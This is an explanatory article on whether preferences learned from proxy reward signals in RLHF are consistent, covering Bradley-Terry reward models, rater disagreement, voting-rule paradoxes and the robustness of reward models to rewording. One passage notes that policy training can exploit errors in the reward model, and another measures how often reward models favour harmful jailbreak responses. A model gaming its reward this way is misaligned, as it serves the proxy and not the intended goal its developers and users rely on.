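# Consistency of preferences learned from proxy reward signals

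## What does it mean for a learned preference to be consistent?

Developers build large language models in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents, which makes it fluent but not yet useful. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of a pretrained Llama model from Meta. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then goes on to discuss executive orders and plant breeders' rights. The second phase, post-training, trains the model to answer the question and stop. Much of this training rewards responses that people or automatic graders judge to be better.

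Developers cannot write a formula for what makes one response better than another, so they train models on a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the goal they have in mind, called the true objective. The proxy can be human ratings, the output of a network that predicts those ratings, a program that checks a maths answer, or a set of written rules. Training on such signals leaves a model disposed to favour some responses and outcomes over others, and researchers call these dispositions its preferences. The preferences are consistent, or coherent, if they agree with one another, so that a single ranking could represent them. Consistency is distinct from fidelity, which is agreement with the true objective, and a model can have either without the other.

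### From a comparison to a trained model

The best-known method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers first fine-tune the pretrained model on example answers so that it responds to requests. They then show raters a prompt with two candidate responses and ask which is better, because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), gives an example from a public dataset in which the prompt asks for the South African president. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that political positions can change and that the user should check a current source, and the rater preferred this longer answer. Some interfaces also record how strongly the rater prefers one response. Lambert's book of the same title describes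 an early eight-point scale from the AI company Anthropic, but training still reduced each judgement to a binary signal.

The developers next fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with a component that produces one number, a score r, for each prompt and response. The Bradley–Terry model connects the scores to the comparisons. It assumes that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

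P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a reward model scores response A 1 point above response B, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Each extra point multiplies the odds by e, roughly 2.7, so *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, describes the gap as the log odds of a labeler's choice. Developers train the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison contributes a loss of −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the labeler's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores 1 point higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower. Adding 10 to every score would change none of these figures, so comparisons fix only the differences between scores. InstructGPT's developers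 set the zero point by convention, giving the labelers' own demonstrations an average score of 0.

In the last step the developers train the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy in this role: a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Pushed hard enough, this process exploits errors in the reward model (the danger that goes by the name of Goodhart's law), so the objective includes a penalty:

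average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the one it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase the score.

The penalty matters for consistency as well as safety, because it makes the trained policy's tendencies depend on earlier training as well as on the reward. At the exact optimum of this objective, the policy's odds of giving response A rather than B equal the starting policy's odds multiplied by e^((r(A) − r(B))/β). If β is 0.5 and A scores 1 point higher, training multiplies the odds of A by e², about 7.4. A policy that initially favoured B by 20 to 1 would still favour B by about 2.7 to 1 after training, even though the reward model ranks A higher.

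RLHF is now one of several post-training methods. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Each method still rewards a measurable proxy for the intended goal. In 2026, Lambert described leading models as going through many rounds of such training.

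### Whose preferences?

The word "preferences" covers different objects at different points in this pipeline, and a good deal of confusion follows from running them together.

Raters' judgements are choices that particular people made between particular responses. These choices can conflict between raters or within one rater, and they can form cycles.

A reward model gives each response to a prompt a single score, so its scores always put those responses in a consistent order, even if the ratings were inconsistent. For example, if two thirds of raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same score. Consistent scores are therefore no evidence that the underlying ratings were consistent. The model may also rank the same responses differently when a question is reworded, because it treats each wording as a separate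 input.

The trained model's own choices are different again. Researchers elicit them by presenting two outcomes or actions, often many times, and recording which one the model picks. It is open to dispute what these choices reveal about the model's internals. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, use "preference" only in the sense that the model behaves as if an ordering had generated its choices, and they make no claim about mechanism. That sense is enough for asking whether the choices are consistent.

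### When choices fit a ranking

Economists and decision theorists have worked out which conditions preferences must meet for numbers to represent them. One condition, completeness, requires that for every pair of options, the chooser either prefers one or values both equally. Valuing two options equally is different from having no verdict on them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a person who would be just as satisfied with an apple as with a banana and the harder case of comparing virtues such as justice and mercy, where there may be no verdict. Many experiments on language models use a forced choice, which makes the model name one of two options and doesn't let it decline or call them equal. This format produces an apparent verdict on every pair, so it cannot show that the model's preferences are complete.

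Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The simplest utility representation theorem is that complete and transitive preferences over any finite set of options have a utility function, which assigns each option a number so that a preferred option always has the higher number. One such function gives each option the number of other options it beats. No utility function can represent a cycle, because U(A) would have to exceed U(B), U(B) exceed U(C), and U(C) exceed U(A). Only the order of the numbers matters, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1.

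A further condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that the preference between A and B stay the same when a third option is added or removed. A rater who picks A when offered only A and B, but picks B when C is also available, violates this condition. When choices vary, the odds of picking A rather than B must not depend on C. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry to larger menus satisfies this condition, sometimes with implausible results. If A and B have equal scores, each is chosen half the time. Adding a near-copy of B with the same score reduces A's share to a third, but a person who was torn between A and B would more likely keep choosing A about half the time.

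### Gambles, and what the scores measure

A ranking alone cannot settle choices under uncertainty. Whether a guaranteed banana is better than a coin flip between an apple and chocolate depends on how strongly the chooser prefers some of these items to others. The independence axiom for gambles, a separate condition despite its similar name, applies to such choices. If the chooser prefers A to B, they must also prefer "A with probability p, otherwise C" to "B with probability p, otherwise C", for every C and every p above 0 and below 1, because the shared chance of C should make no difference. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

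By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, preferences over gambles satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity if and only if some utility function ranks every gamble by its expected value. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit. For example, if the apple has utility 1 and chocolate has utility 0, and a person finds a banana exactly as good as a 70% chance of the apple and a 30% chance of chocolate, the banana's utility must be 0.7. The theorem establishes only that the choices are consistent enough for one set of numbers to describe them, not that the chooser calculates anything or that the utilities are sensible.

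Bowling and colleagues show that a reasonable-sounding goal, maximising one quantity subject to a limit on another, can violate independence. For example, an automated taxi might be asked to be as fast as possible while keeping its average energy use within a budget. A fast route that overspends by one unit then ranks below a slow route that is exactly on budget. But if each route is mixed, half and half, with a slow trip that underspends by one unit, both mixtures stay within budget on average, and the one containing the fast route ranks higher. Because the preference reverses, no single utility function represents the goal.

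A policy is in effect a gamble over responses, and RLHF ranks policies by average score. This treats the reward model's scores as von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. But the scores come from how predictably raters choose, which need not track how much is at stake. A spelling mistake that nearly every rater notices can produce a larger gap than a dangerous error in medical advice that only a few notice. Lambert questions more broadly whether the theorem applies here, because measured human preferences shift with time and with how an interface displays the options, and they may fail transitivity as the setting grows more complex.

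### Choices that vary from one sample to the next

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same model can pick A over B on one run and B over A on the next. Because a single reversal is weak evidence of inconsistency, researchers work with probabilities, where P(A over B) is the share of runs in which the model picks A over B. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half, then P(A over C) is also at least one half. Under the same condition, strong stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least as large as the larger of the other two probabilities.

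Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds multiply (7 to 3 times 4 to 1), so it should pick A over C about 90% of the time. If it picked A over C only 60% of the time, the majority choices would still rank A above B and B above C, but strong stochastic transitivity would fail.

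Strong stochastic transitivity allows a test that does not depend on one particular formula. A random utility model gives each option a fixed score and attributes all variation to noise. Chawla and colleagues observe that every such model satisfies strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Violations beyond what limited sampling would produce therefore rule out all random utility models with such noise, including Bradley–Terry.

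The proviso about noise matters, however, because options with stable average scores can violate the strong condition when some are noisier than others. Suppose A always scores 2, B always scores 1, and C's score averages 0 with a standard deviation of 4. A beats B every time, B beats C about 60% of the time, and A beats C about 69% of the time. The strong condition fails because it requires A to beat C 100% of the time, yet the average scores still rank A above B and B above C. A violation therefore shows that fixed scores with uniform noise cannot explain the choices, but it does not by itself show that no stable ranking exists.

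### When a course of behaviour has a reward

The options so far have been single items, but an agent that acts over many steps needs preferences over whole courses of behaviour. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a reward at each step can express these preferences. The most general form of this assumption is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

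Bowling and colleagues identify the conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They begin with preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions guarantee a utility for each complete history. One could then define the reward at each step as the change in that utility, but computing it might require a memory of everything that had happened. Standard reinforcement learning uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step, and this requires a fifth condition. If the same step is added before two possible futures, the strength of preference between them must be multiplied by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, that depends on the added step and not on the futures. Utility equals a reward for the current step plus γ times the utility of what follows if and only if all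 five conditions hold.

The fifth condition excludes some ordinary wishes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. One is to move always in the same direction on a grid, with any direction allowed. Another is to take a different action in each of two states. For example, an agent might visit two rooms in turn whatever it does, and choose left or right in each. The acceptable policies are left-then-right and right-then-left. Each policy's value is the sum of one reward per room, so the values of the two acceptable policies add up to the same total as the values of left-left and right-right. If both acceptable policies are optimal, the other two must be optimal as well.

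Abel and colleagues found such cases in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions, and some of the sets had no reward that made exactly those policies optimal. Rewards could express more of the sets when the acceptable policies only had to beat all the others and didn't have to be equally good. The paper's algorithm finds a suitable reward in polynomial time if one exists and otherwise reports failure. A designer can avoid this limit by letting the reward depend on a record of earlier steps.

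In standard RLHF, the reward model scores each complete response as one action, so it can reward how the parts of a reply fit together but not how separate replies do. Suppose developers want a model to give the same verdict on two wordings of a yes-or-no question and do not mind which verdict it gives. Any reward that scores each answer separately and makes both yes-yes and no-no optimal must score yes and no equally on each wording, so it makes the mixed pairs optimal too. To reward agreement itself, a grader has to see both answers together.

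### Consistent and wrong

A preference can meet all of these conditions without matching what anybody wanted. Consider a grader that always prefers the longer of two answers and treats answers of equal length as equal. It can compare any two answers, its preferences never form a cycle, and adding a third answer never changes how it ranks the first two. Its utility function is word count. If it ranks gambles by expected word count, it also satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Yet it is useless as a judge of answers, because it always prefers a padded false answer to a short true one.

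A grader that counts words could also go unnoticed for a while. In the example of the South African president, the rater preferred the longer answer, so the grader would have agreed. The two disagree only when the better answer is shorter, and a dataset with few such comparisons gives a reward model little evidence for distinguishing quality from length. The word-counting grader is an exaggerated case of a real problem, as Lambert lists verbosity among the biases that pass from preference data into trained models.

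A rater can also violate transitivity while still tracking which answers are better. Consider a rater who judges each pair correctly four times in five, with independent errors. On any three answers with a true order, this rater's judgements form a cycle 16% of the time, so they are less transitive than the word-counter's, which never form one. But the errors cancel over enough repeated judgements, so a majority vote recovers the true order, while repeating the word-counter's judgements gives the same wrong order each time.

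## Are human ratings consistent enough to learn from?

When two people compare the same pair of model responses, they often disagree about which is better. *DMoERM* (2024), a paper on reward modelling, reports 60–75% agreement in early preference datasets, from 2019 to 2023. Raters who picked at random would agree 50% of the time.

Many of these disagreements are mild. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares how trained in-house annotators and people hired from the general public judged 209 pairs of responses. The two groups gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group preferred a response and the other called the pair a tie, which a forced choice would have hidden.

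Other disagreements reflect what people want from an answer. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts the causes of disagreement in 100 randomly chosen examples from each of two datasets. Raters differed over how long an answer should be, how to lay it out, and whether the model should have refused. For creative requests, their choices often depended on taste. In a small experiment, *DMoERM* found that annotators agreed more on the overall winner if they first scored five separate qualities, such as readability and logic.

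Scores for single responses can look far more consistent than comparisons. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967. But when responses vary widely in quality, people's ratings can correlate strongly even if the same people would disagree about which of two similar responses is better. RLHF often relies on comparisons between similar responses.

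### The same rater, asked twice

Raters may disagree because they want different things or because each is unsure, and only asking them the same questions again can separate the two explanations. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. One answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they chose the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% where they had originally called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better".

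The test is small, and chance could explain the gap between strong and slight preferences. A change from a preference to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat, so not every failure was a reversal. Still, the researchers kept only the strong preferences for their reward model, leaving 291 of the 821 usable judgements.

A repeat rate of 68% could come from the error-prone rater of the previous section, who is right four times in five and so repeats a choice with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two such raters who wanted the same thing would also agree with each other 68% of the time. Noise alone could therefore produce the agreement rates in early datasets, but so could perfectly consistent raters with different tastes. Collecting more ratings would average out noise but would not remove differences in taste.

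*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes that developers include duplicate items in an annotator's ordinary work and tie pay to how often the two labels match. In the paper's analysis, this often measures an annotator's care better than comparing their labels with an expert's, especially on items that split people evenly, where a careful annotator may well disagree with the expert. The check cannot catch a steady bias, however, since the word-counting grader would label both copies the same way every time.

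*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for unstable ratings in two public datasets that use 100-point scales. In PRISM, people rate chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. The paper counted a rater as inconsistent when they gave two very similar items scores at least 15 points apart. This happened in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

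The PluriHarms figure needs careful interpretation because the pool included prompts that the researchers expected to differ in harmfulness. On three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, a rater's two scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a rewording of it. In PRISM, one rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These rates do not directly apply to comparisons, because a person who scores more harshly on some days may still rank two responses in the same order.

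Averaging ratings removes errors only if they fall equally on both sides. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. But the scale may explain part of the pattern, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to vary and will look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing the least consistent raters would produce a better reward model.

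### Preferences that form when someone asks

Psychologists found unstable and intransitive preferences long before anyone trained a reward model. In 1969 Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles that ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, with each step adding 1/24 to the probability and taking 25 cents off the prize. Participants tended to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but when they compared the two ends of the series, they noticed the difference and chose the likelier prize, so their preferences formed a cycle. Tversky had selected participants who showed this tendency in a preliminary session, so the experiment demonstrated that such cycles exist but not how common they are.

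A rater could fall into the same pattern with a series of drafts, each slightly less accurate but noticeably friendlier than the one before. The rater might prefer each new draft to the previous one but still prefer the first draft to the last.

The form of the question can also change how people rank the options. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported preference reversals, in which people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had turned down. A developer might therefore get opposite rankings from the same people by collecting comparisons instead of numerical ratings. Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind.

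A constructed preference can still be worth learning. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be reasonable. They object to treating two other cases the same way. In one, the rater has no opinion and answers because the task requires it. In the other, the rater's choice depends on wording or presentation order, which the model should not learn. All three can produce the same 75%, and a random utility model fitted to that figure alone cannot distinguish them.

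### How consistent raters make an inconsistent crowd

Raters' combined judgements can form a cycle even if every rater has a stable, transitive ranking. Suppose three equal groups rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, from best to worst. Then two-thirds of raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

If the data contain equal numbers of each comparison, the fitted Bradley–Terry scores are equal (see the previous section), so the reward does not favour any response. RLHF with a KL penalty would then leave the odds among the three responses the same as in the starting policy, however many people had given their views.

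The scores separate when the developers ask about some pairs more often than others. Suppose they collect ten times as many comparisons of A and B as of either other pair. The best fit now ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that 57% of raters prefer A to C, although two thirds prefer C to A. The raters' preferences haven't changed, so the new order comes entirely from the developers' choice of which pair to ask about most.

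The same arithmetic applies to one person who switches between three rankings at different times. That person's majority choices form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive.

### How strength of preference gets lost

Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B by 0.2 units of utility, and 40% prefer B to A by 3 units. On average, B is better by 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1.08 units. But each vote records only which option the user prefers, not how strongly. If everyone votes without error, A wins 60% of comparisons and the reward model scores A about 0.41 points higher than B.

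Inconsistency in people's choices can reveal some information about how strongly they prefer one option. For example, suppose 60% of users slightly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. If each user's choices followed a Bradley–Terry model of their own utilities, the first group might pick A only 55% of the time, while the second picked B 95% of the time. A would then win just 35% of comparisons, so B would get the higher score even though most users prefer A.

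However, how often people choose an option only partly reflects how strongly they prefer it. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a population in which 70% prefer one option by 1 unit and 30% prefer the other by much more. The 70% choose their favourite about 73% of the time, so it wins 51% of all comparisons even if the 30% never choose it. Once the 30% nearly always choose their own favourite, making their preference a thousand times stronger would barely change the data.

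*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises college applicants. Its developers ask customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most customers then have a little less to read, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college.

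Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when raters differ in ways the data do not record, no method that uses only comparisons can always rank options by mean utility, even with unlimited comparisons. This is because two populations with different mean utilities can produce identical comparisons.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when raters' choices depend on hidden context, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which can differ from ranking them by mean utility. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's identity, income or reading of the instructions. A response's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. The result assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model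 flexible enough to give any response any score.

Consider five raters. Three rank the responses A-B-C, and two rank them B-C-A.

| Response | Share preferring it to the others | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 40% over A, 100% over C | 70% |
| C | 40% over A, 0% over B | 20% |

The reward model puts B first, although a majority prefers A to B and a majority prefers A to C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) identifies this as a known weakness of Borda voting that RLHF inherits. Borda voting can fail to choose an option that a majority prefers to each of the others. If the developers had never generated C, the reward model would have ranked A above B.

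Someone who wanted a broadly acceptable response might reasonably choose B, because every rater ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank A last. The problem is that a developer who fits a reward model adopts this voting rule without deciding to, and so lets the choice of alternatives affect the outcome.

The rule also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three raters who favour A claimed to rank the responses A-C-B, B's Borda count would fall to 40% and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this incentive is a general property of Borda voting.

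The Borda order matches the order by mean utility when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every response. This assumption describes ordinary noise in judging quality reasonably well, but it fits the Pell Grant case poorly because opinions there vary far more about one kind of content than about others.

### When everyone agrees and the reward does not

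Voting theorists judge voting rules by conditions called axioms. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) applies two of them to reward models. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the scores follow that ranking. Borda voting satisfies Pareto optimality but can fail pairwise majority consistency. It fails for the five raters above, whose majorities all agree with the ranking A-B-C.

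Ge and colleagues prove that a linear reward model can fail both. Such a model scores each response as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide family of other convex losses, and it holds even if a linear reward could represent each rater's ranking. The same few weights must score every response, so fitting many disputed comparisons can push the weights to values that misorder a pair on which everyone agrees.

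*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) illustrates how restrictive linear scores are. If three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so the middle response can never come first, even if raters prefer it. The paper also reports an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof, but finds that the proof can be corrected and the theorem stands.

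*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats each principle in a set of written rules as a voter, so that one voter prefers the more helpful response and another the less toxic one. A linear reward function can still give the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic, and so can a polynomial of limited degree. But if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space evenly, the fitted reward agrees with the voters whenever they are unanimous, though it can still go against a majority.

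Ge and colleagues instead change the rule for combining rankings. Their method orders responses by how many head-to-head majority votes each one wins. It then fills the ranking from the top, choosing the highest remaining response that a linear reward can put in each position without violating unanimity. This satisfies both axioms, but it works only if some linear reward can satisfy unanimity. Nasipuri and colleagues drop that requirement by adding the smallest possible adjustment to each response's linear score. These adjustments exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed model has to use the linear part alone. On a dataset with labels from individual annotators, a version of the method designed for deployment reduced violations of the two axioms by 16% compared with an ordinary linear fit.

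The unanimity failures matter most for reward models that score frozen features. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, and a fully flexible model would satisfy unanimity because Borda voting does. A real reward model has limited capacity and is trained on only a small sample of comparisons, so it falls somewhere between these two cases.

### How much welfare can be lost

The Borda result identifies the rule but doesn't measure the harm it can do. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures that harm by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. The paper assumes that each user has utilities between 0 and 1 and makes noisy choices according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. The parameter s sets how sharply choices follow utilities. At s = 5, a user who values one response at 1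 and another at 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s / 2) × (1 + e^−s) / (1 − e^−s)

At s = 5 this is about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than 39% of the best achievable average. The proof uses a small minority who value one response at 1 and a large majority who value every other response very slightly. With the right group sizes, every pair of responses splits the vote evenly, so the data don't show which response the minority values.

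Without a KL penalty, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this expression, about 6.4 at s = 5, which guarantees at least 16% of the best average. With a KL limit, the worst case grows exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with a very popular response C and two weaker ones, A and B. Most users slightly prefer A to B, but a tiny minority loves B. Nearly all the comparisons are between C and either A or B. Because of the minority, B beats C slightly more often than A does, so B gets a higher score than A. If the starting policy almost never produces C, the KL limit prevents RLHF from moving much probability to C. RLHF instead moves nearly all the probability to B, which almost nobody wants.

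These are worst cases, not estimates for a typical system. The exponential example also requires comparisons drawn from a very different mix of responses than the starting policy produces. Developers often have raters compare responses from the model they are about to train, and Gölz and colleagues do not establish how bad the worst case is in that setting.

### Keeping the disagreement

One way to handle disagreement in ratings is to train a reward model that represents it alongside the average score. Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional models predict a distribution of scores for each response, either as a mean and variance or as probabilities over a fixed set of values. Training maximises the probability that a score drawn from the preferred response's distribution exceeds one drawn from the other's. A wide distribution suggests that the response's value depends on something the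 data do not record.

The researchers tested this on a public Anthropic dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained on the combined data without recording which quality each rater had judged. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness data alone, 77% for harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture indicated that the data combined two standards.

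They then used the spread to guard against jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one on 25% of these prompts. A distributional model that scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution did so on 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. The improvement on jailbreaks came from the cautious scoring, since the same model's jailbreak rate was 32% when it used average scores. Cautious scoring can also rank a response that most people love and a few dislike below one that nobody minds. The experiment tested only how the reward models scored responses and did not train a chatbot with them.

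Mixture models fit a separate reward for each of several hidden groups. In the Condorcet example, a mixture could in principle recover all three rankings, but it would normally need several comparisons from each rater and a record of who made them. Gölz and colleagues point out that nobody can sort users into groups from one anonymous comparison each. Aouad and colleagues add that mixtures take more computation and often can't be identified from the data. Even with a perfect mixture, the developer would still have to choose between giving each group its own answer and combining the groups' rewards by some rule.

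### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues keep a single reward but change how training treats errors. The ordinary loss fits the reward to the percentage of raters who prefer each response, but when raters disagree, those percentages give too little weight to people with strong views. The sign estimator only counts how often the reward fails to give the higher score to the response a rater chose. The best order for two responses is therefore the same whether the majority is narrow or wide.

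This method ranks responses correctly by their mean utility if people's departures from the average are symmetric, meaning that a departure in one direction is as common as an equal departure in the other. In any pair, the majority then favours the response with the higher mean. Aouad and colleagues tested the method on simulated people modelled on real users, without enforcing symmetry. The method's rewards disagreed with the population's average preferences on 8% of comparisons, compared with 12% for the standard fit.

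With the five raters above, the sign estimator would put A first, in line with every majority. But it does not help in the noiseless 60/40 case, where the preferences are lopsided and the majority favours the response with the lower mean. In a Condorcet cycle it can satisfy only two of the three majorities, with no basis for choosing which two. It also needs a lot of data. For linear rewards, the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes about eight times as many comparisons.

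### Learning without a ranking

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which does not assume that one score per response can explain the ratings. It uses the probability that a rater would prefer one response to another, so preferences can form a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Training is framed as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and a player's payoff is how often raters would prefer its responses to the other player's. The goal is an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time on average against any other policy. The usual KL limit applies to both players.

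With the five raters and no KL limit, the equilibrium policy always gives A, because A beats both alternatives. In the Condorcet cycle, it gives each of the three responses a third of the time, because a policy that favoured one of them would lose to the response that beats it. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's distortion never exceeds the lower bound above, about 2.5 at s = 5, for any mix of comparisons and any KL limit. This guarantee holds because the policy must win at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility.

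The guarantee covers one prompt at a time and assumes that training finds the equilibrium, which is harder than maximising a fixed score. The method also produces no score that developers could use to rank or filter responses. When preferences form a cycle, two people who ask the same question may get different answers by design. The method also cannot recover strength of preference that the votes never recorded, so in the noiseless 60/40 case it gives A every time.

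## Do reward models, AI judges and written rules apply one standard?

People rate only a small share of the responses a model produces during training. An automatic grader scores the rest. It may be a reward model, a language model acting as a judge, or a judge that works from written rules. Developers might hope that a single grader would at least be more consistent than the many human raters behind it.

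A reward model is consistent in one respect, because giving each response a single score prevents cycles in its preferences among the responses to a prompt. But this guarantee applies only to exact strings of text. Suppose response A scores 2, response B scores 1, and a paraphrase of A scores 0. The three strings are ranked consistently, but if A and its paraphrase count as the same answer, that answer both beats B and loses to B.

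### Rewording the same answers

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) measured how often rewording changes which of two responses a reward model scores higher. They started from RewardBench, a public test in which each item pairs a prompt with a better and a worse response. The best reward models pick the better response at least 95% of the time. The researchers altered the items in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged. Some alterations were trivial, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of a text. Others imitated ordinary noise, including typos, paraphrases, and translation into Spanish and back. The rest targeted particular subjects, such as maths and code. They compared rankings rather than raw scores because stray quotation marks might justifiably lower the scores of both responses.

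All ten reward models, large and small, lost accuracy when the test items were altered, and some alterations pushed accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing. One reason is that in RewardBench's maths items, every correct answer appears in a box and every wrong one follows the heading "Answer". Swapping the two formats could cut accuracy from more than 95% to 73%, so part of the original accuracy had come from recognising the format.

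Some of the alterations were harsh, such as one that labelled each line of correct code "bad" and each line of wrong code "good". A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a few by hand. But accuracy also fell sharply with the kinds of noise ordinary users produce.

Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores. For a response y with human score s and a paraphrase y′, the loss was

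(r(y) − s)² + α × (r(y) − r(y′))²

The first term pulls the score towards the human rating. The second penalises any difference between the scores for the two wordings, and α, which the researchers set to 10, controls its weight. A model that gave every response the same score would make the second term zero, so only the first term makes the scores follow the human ratings. The table shows how often each model picked the better response.

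| Type of item | Standard model, original wording | Standard model, altered | Paraphrase-trained model, original wording | Paraphrase-trained model, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Maths and code | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The loss of accuracy shrank in every category, even though training had used only paraphrases and the test included many other alterations. On safety items, however, the paraphrase-trained model was less accurate than the standard one, even when the items were altered. The researchers attribute this to a lack of safety examples in the training data.

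More consistent scores also seemed to lead to better responses. The researchers used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses and, separately, to choose examples for fine-tuning. Responses obtained with the paraphrase-trained model won up to 59% of comparisons against those obtained with the standard one. The language model that wrote the paraphrases also judged these comparisons, and no people checked its verdicts.

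### Similar prompts with different answers

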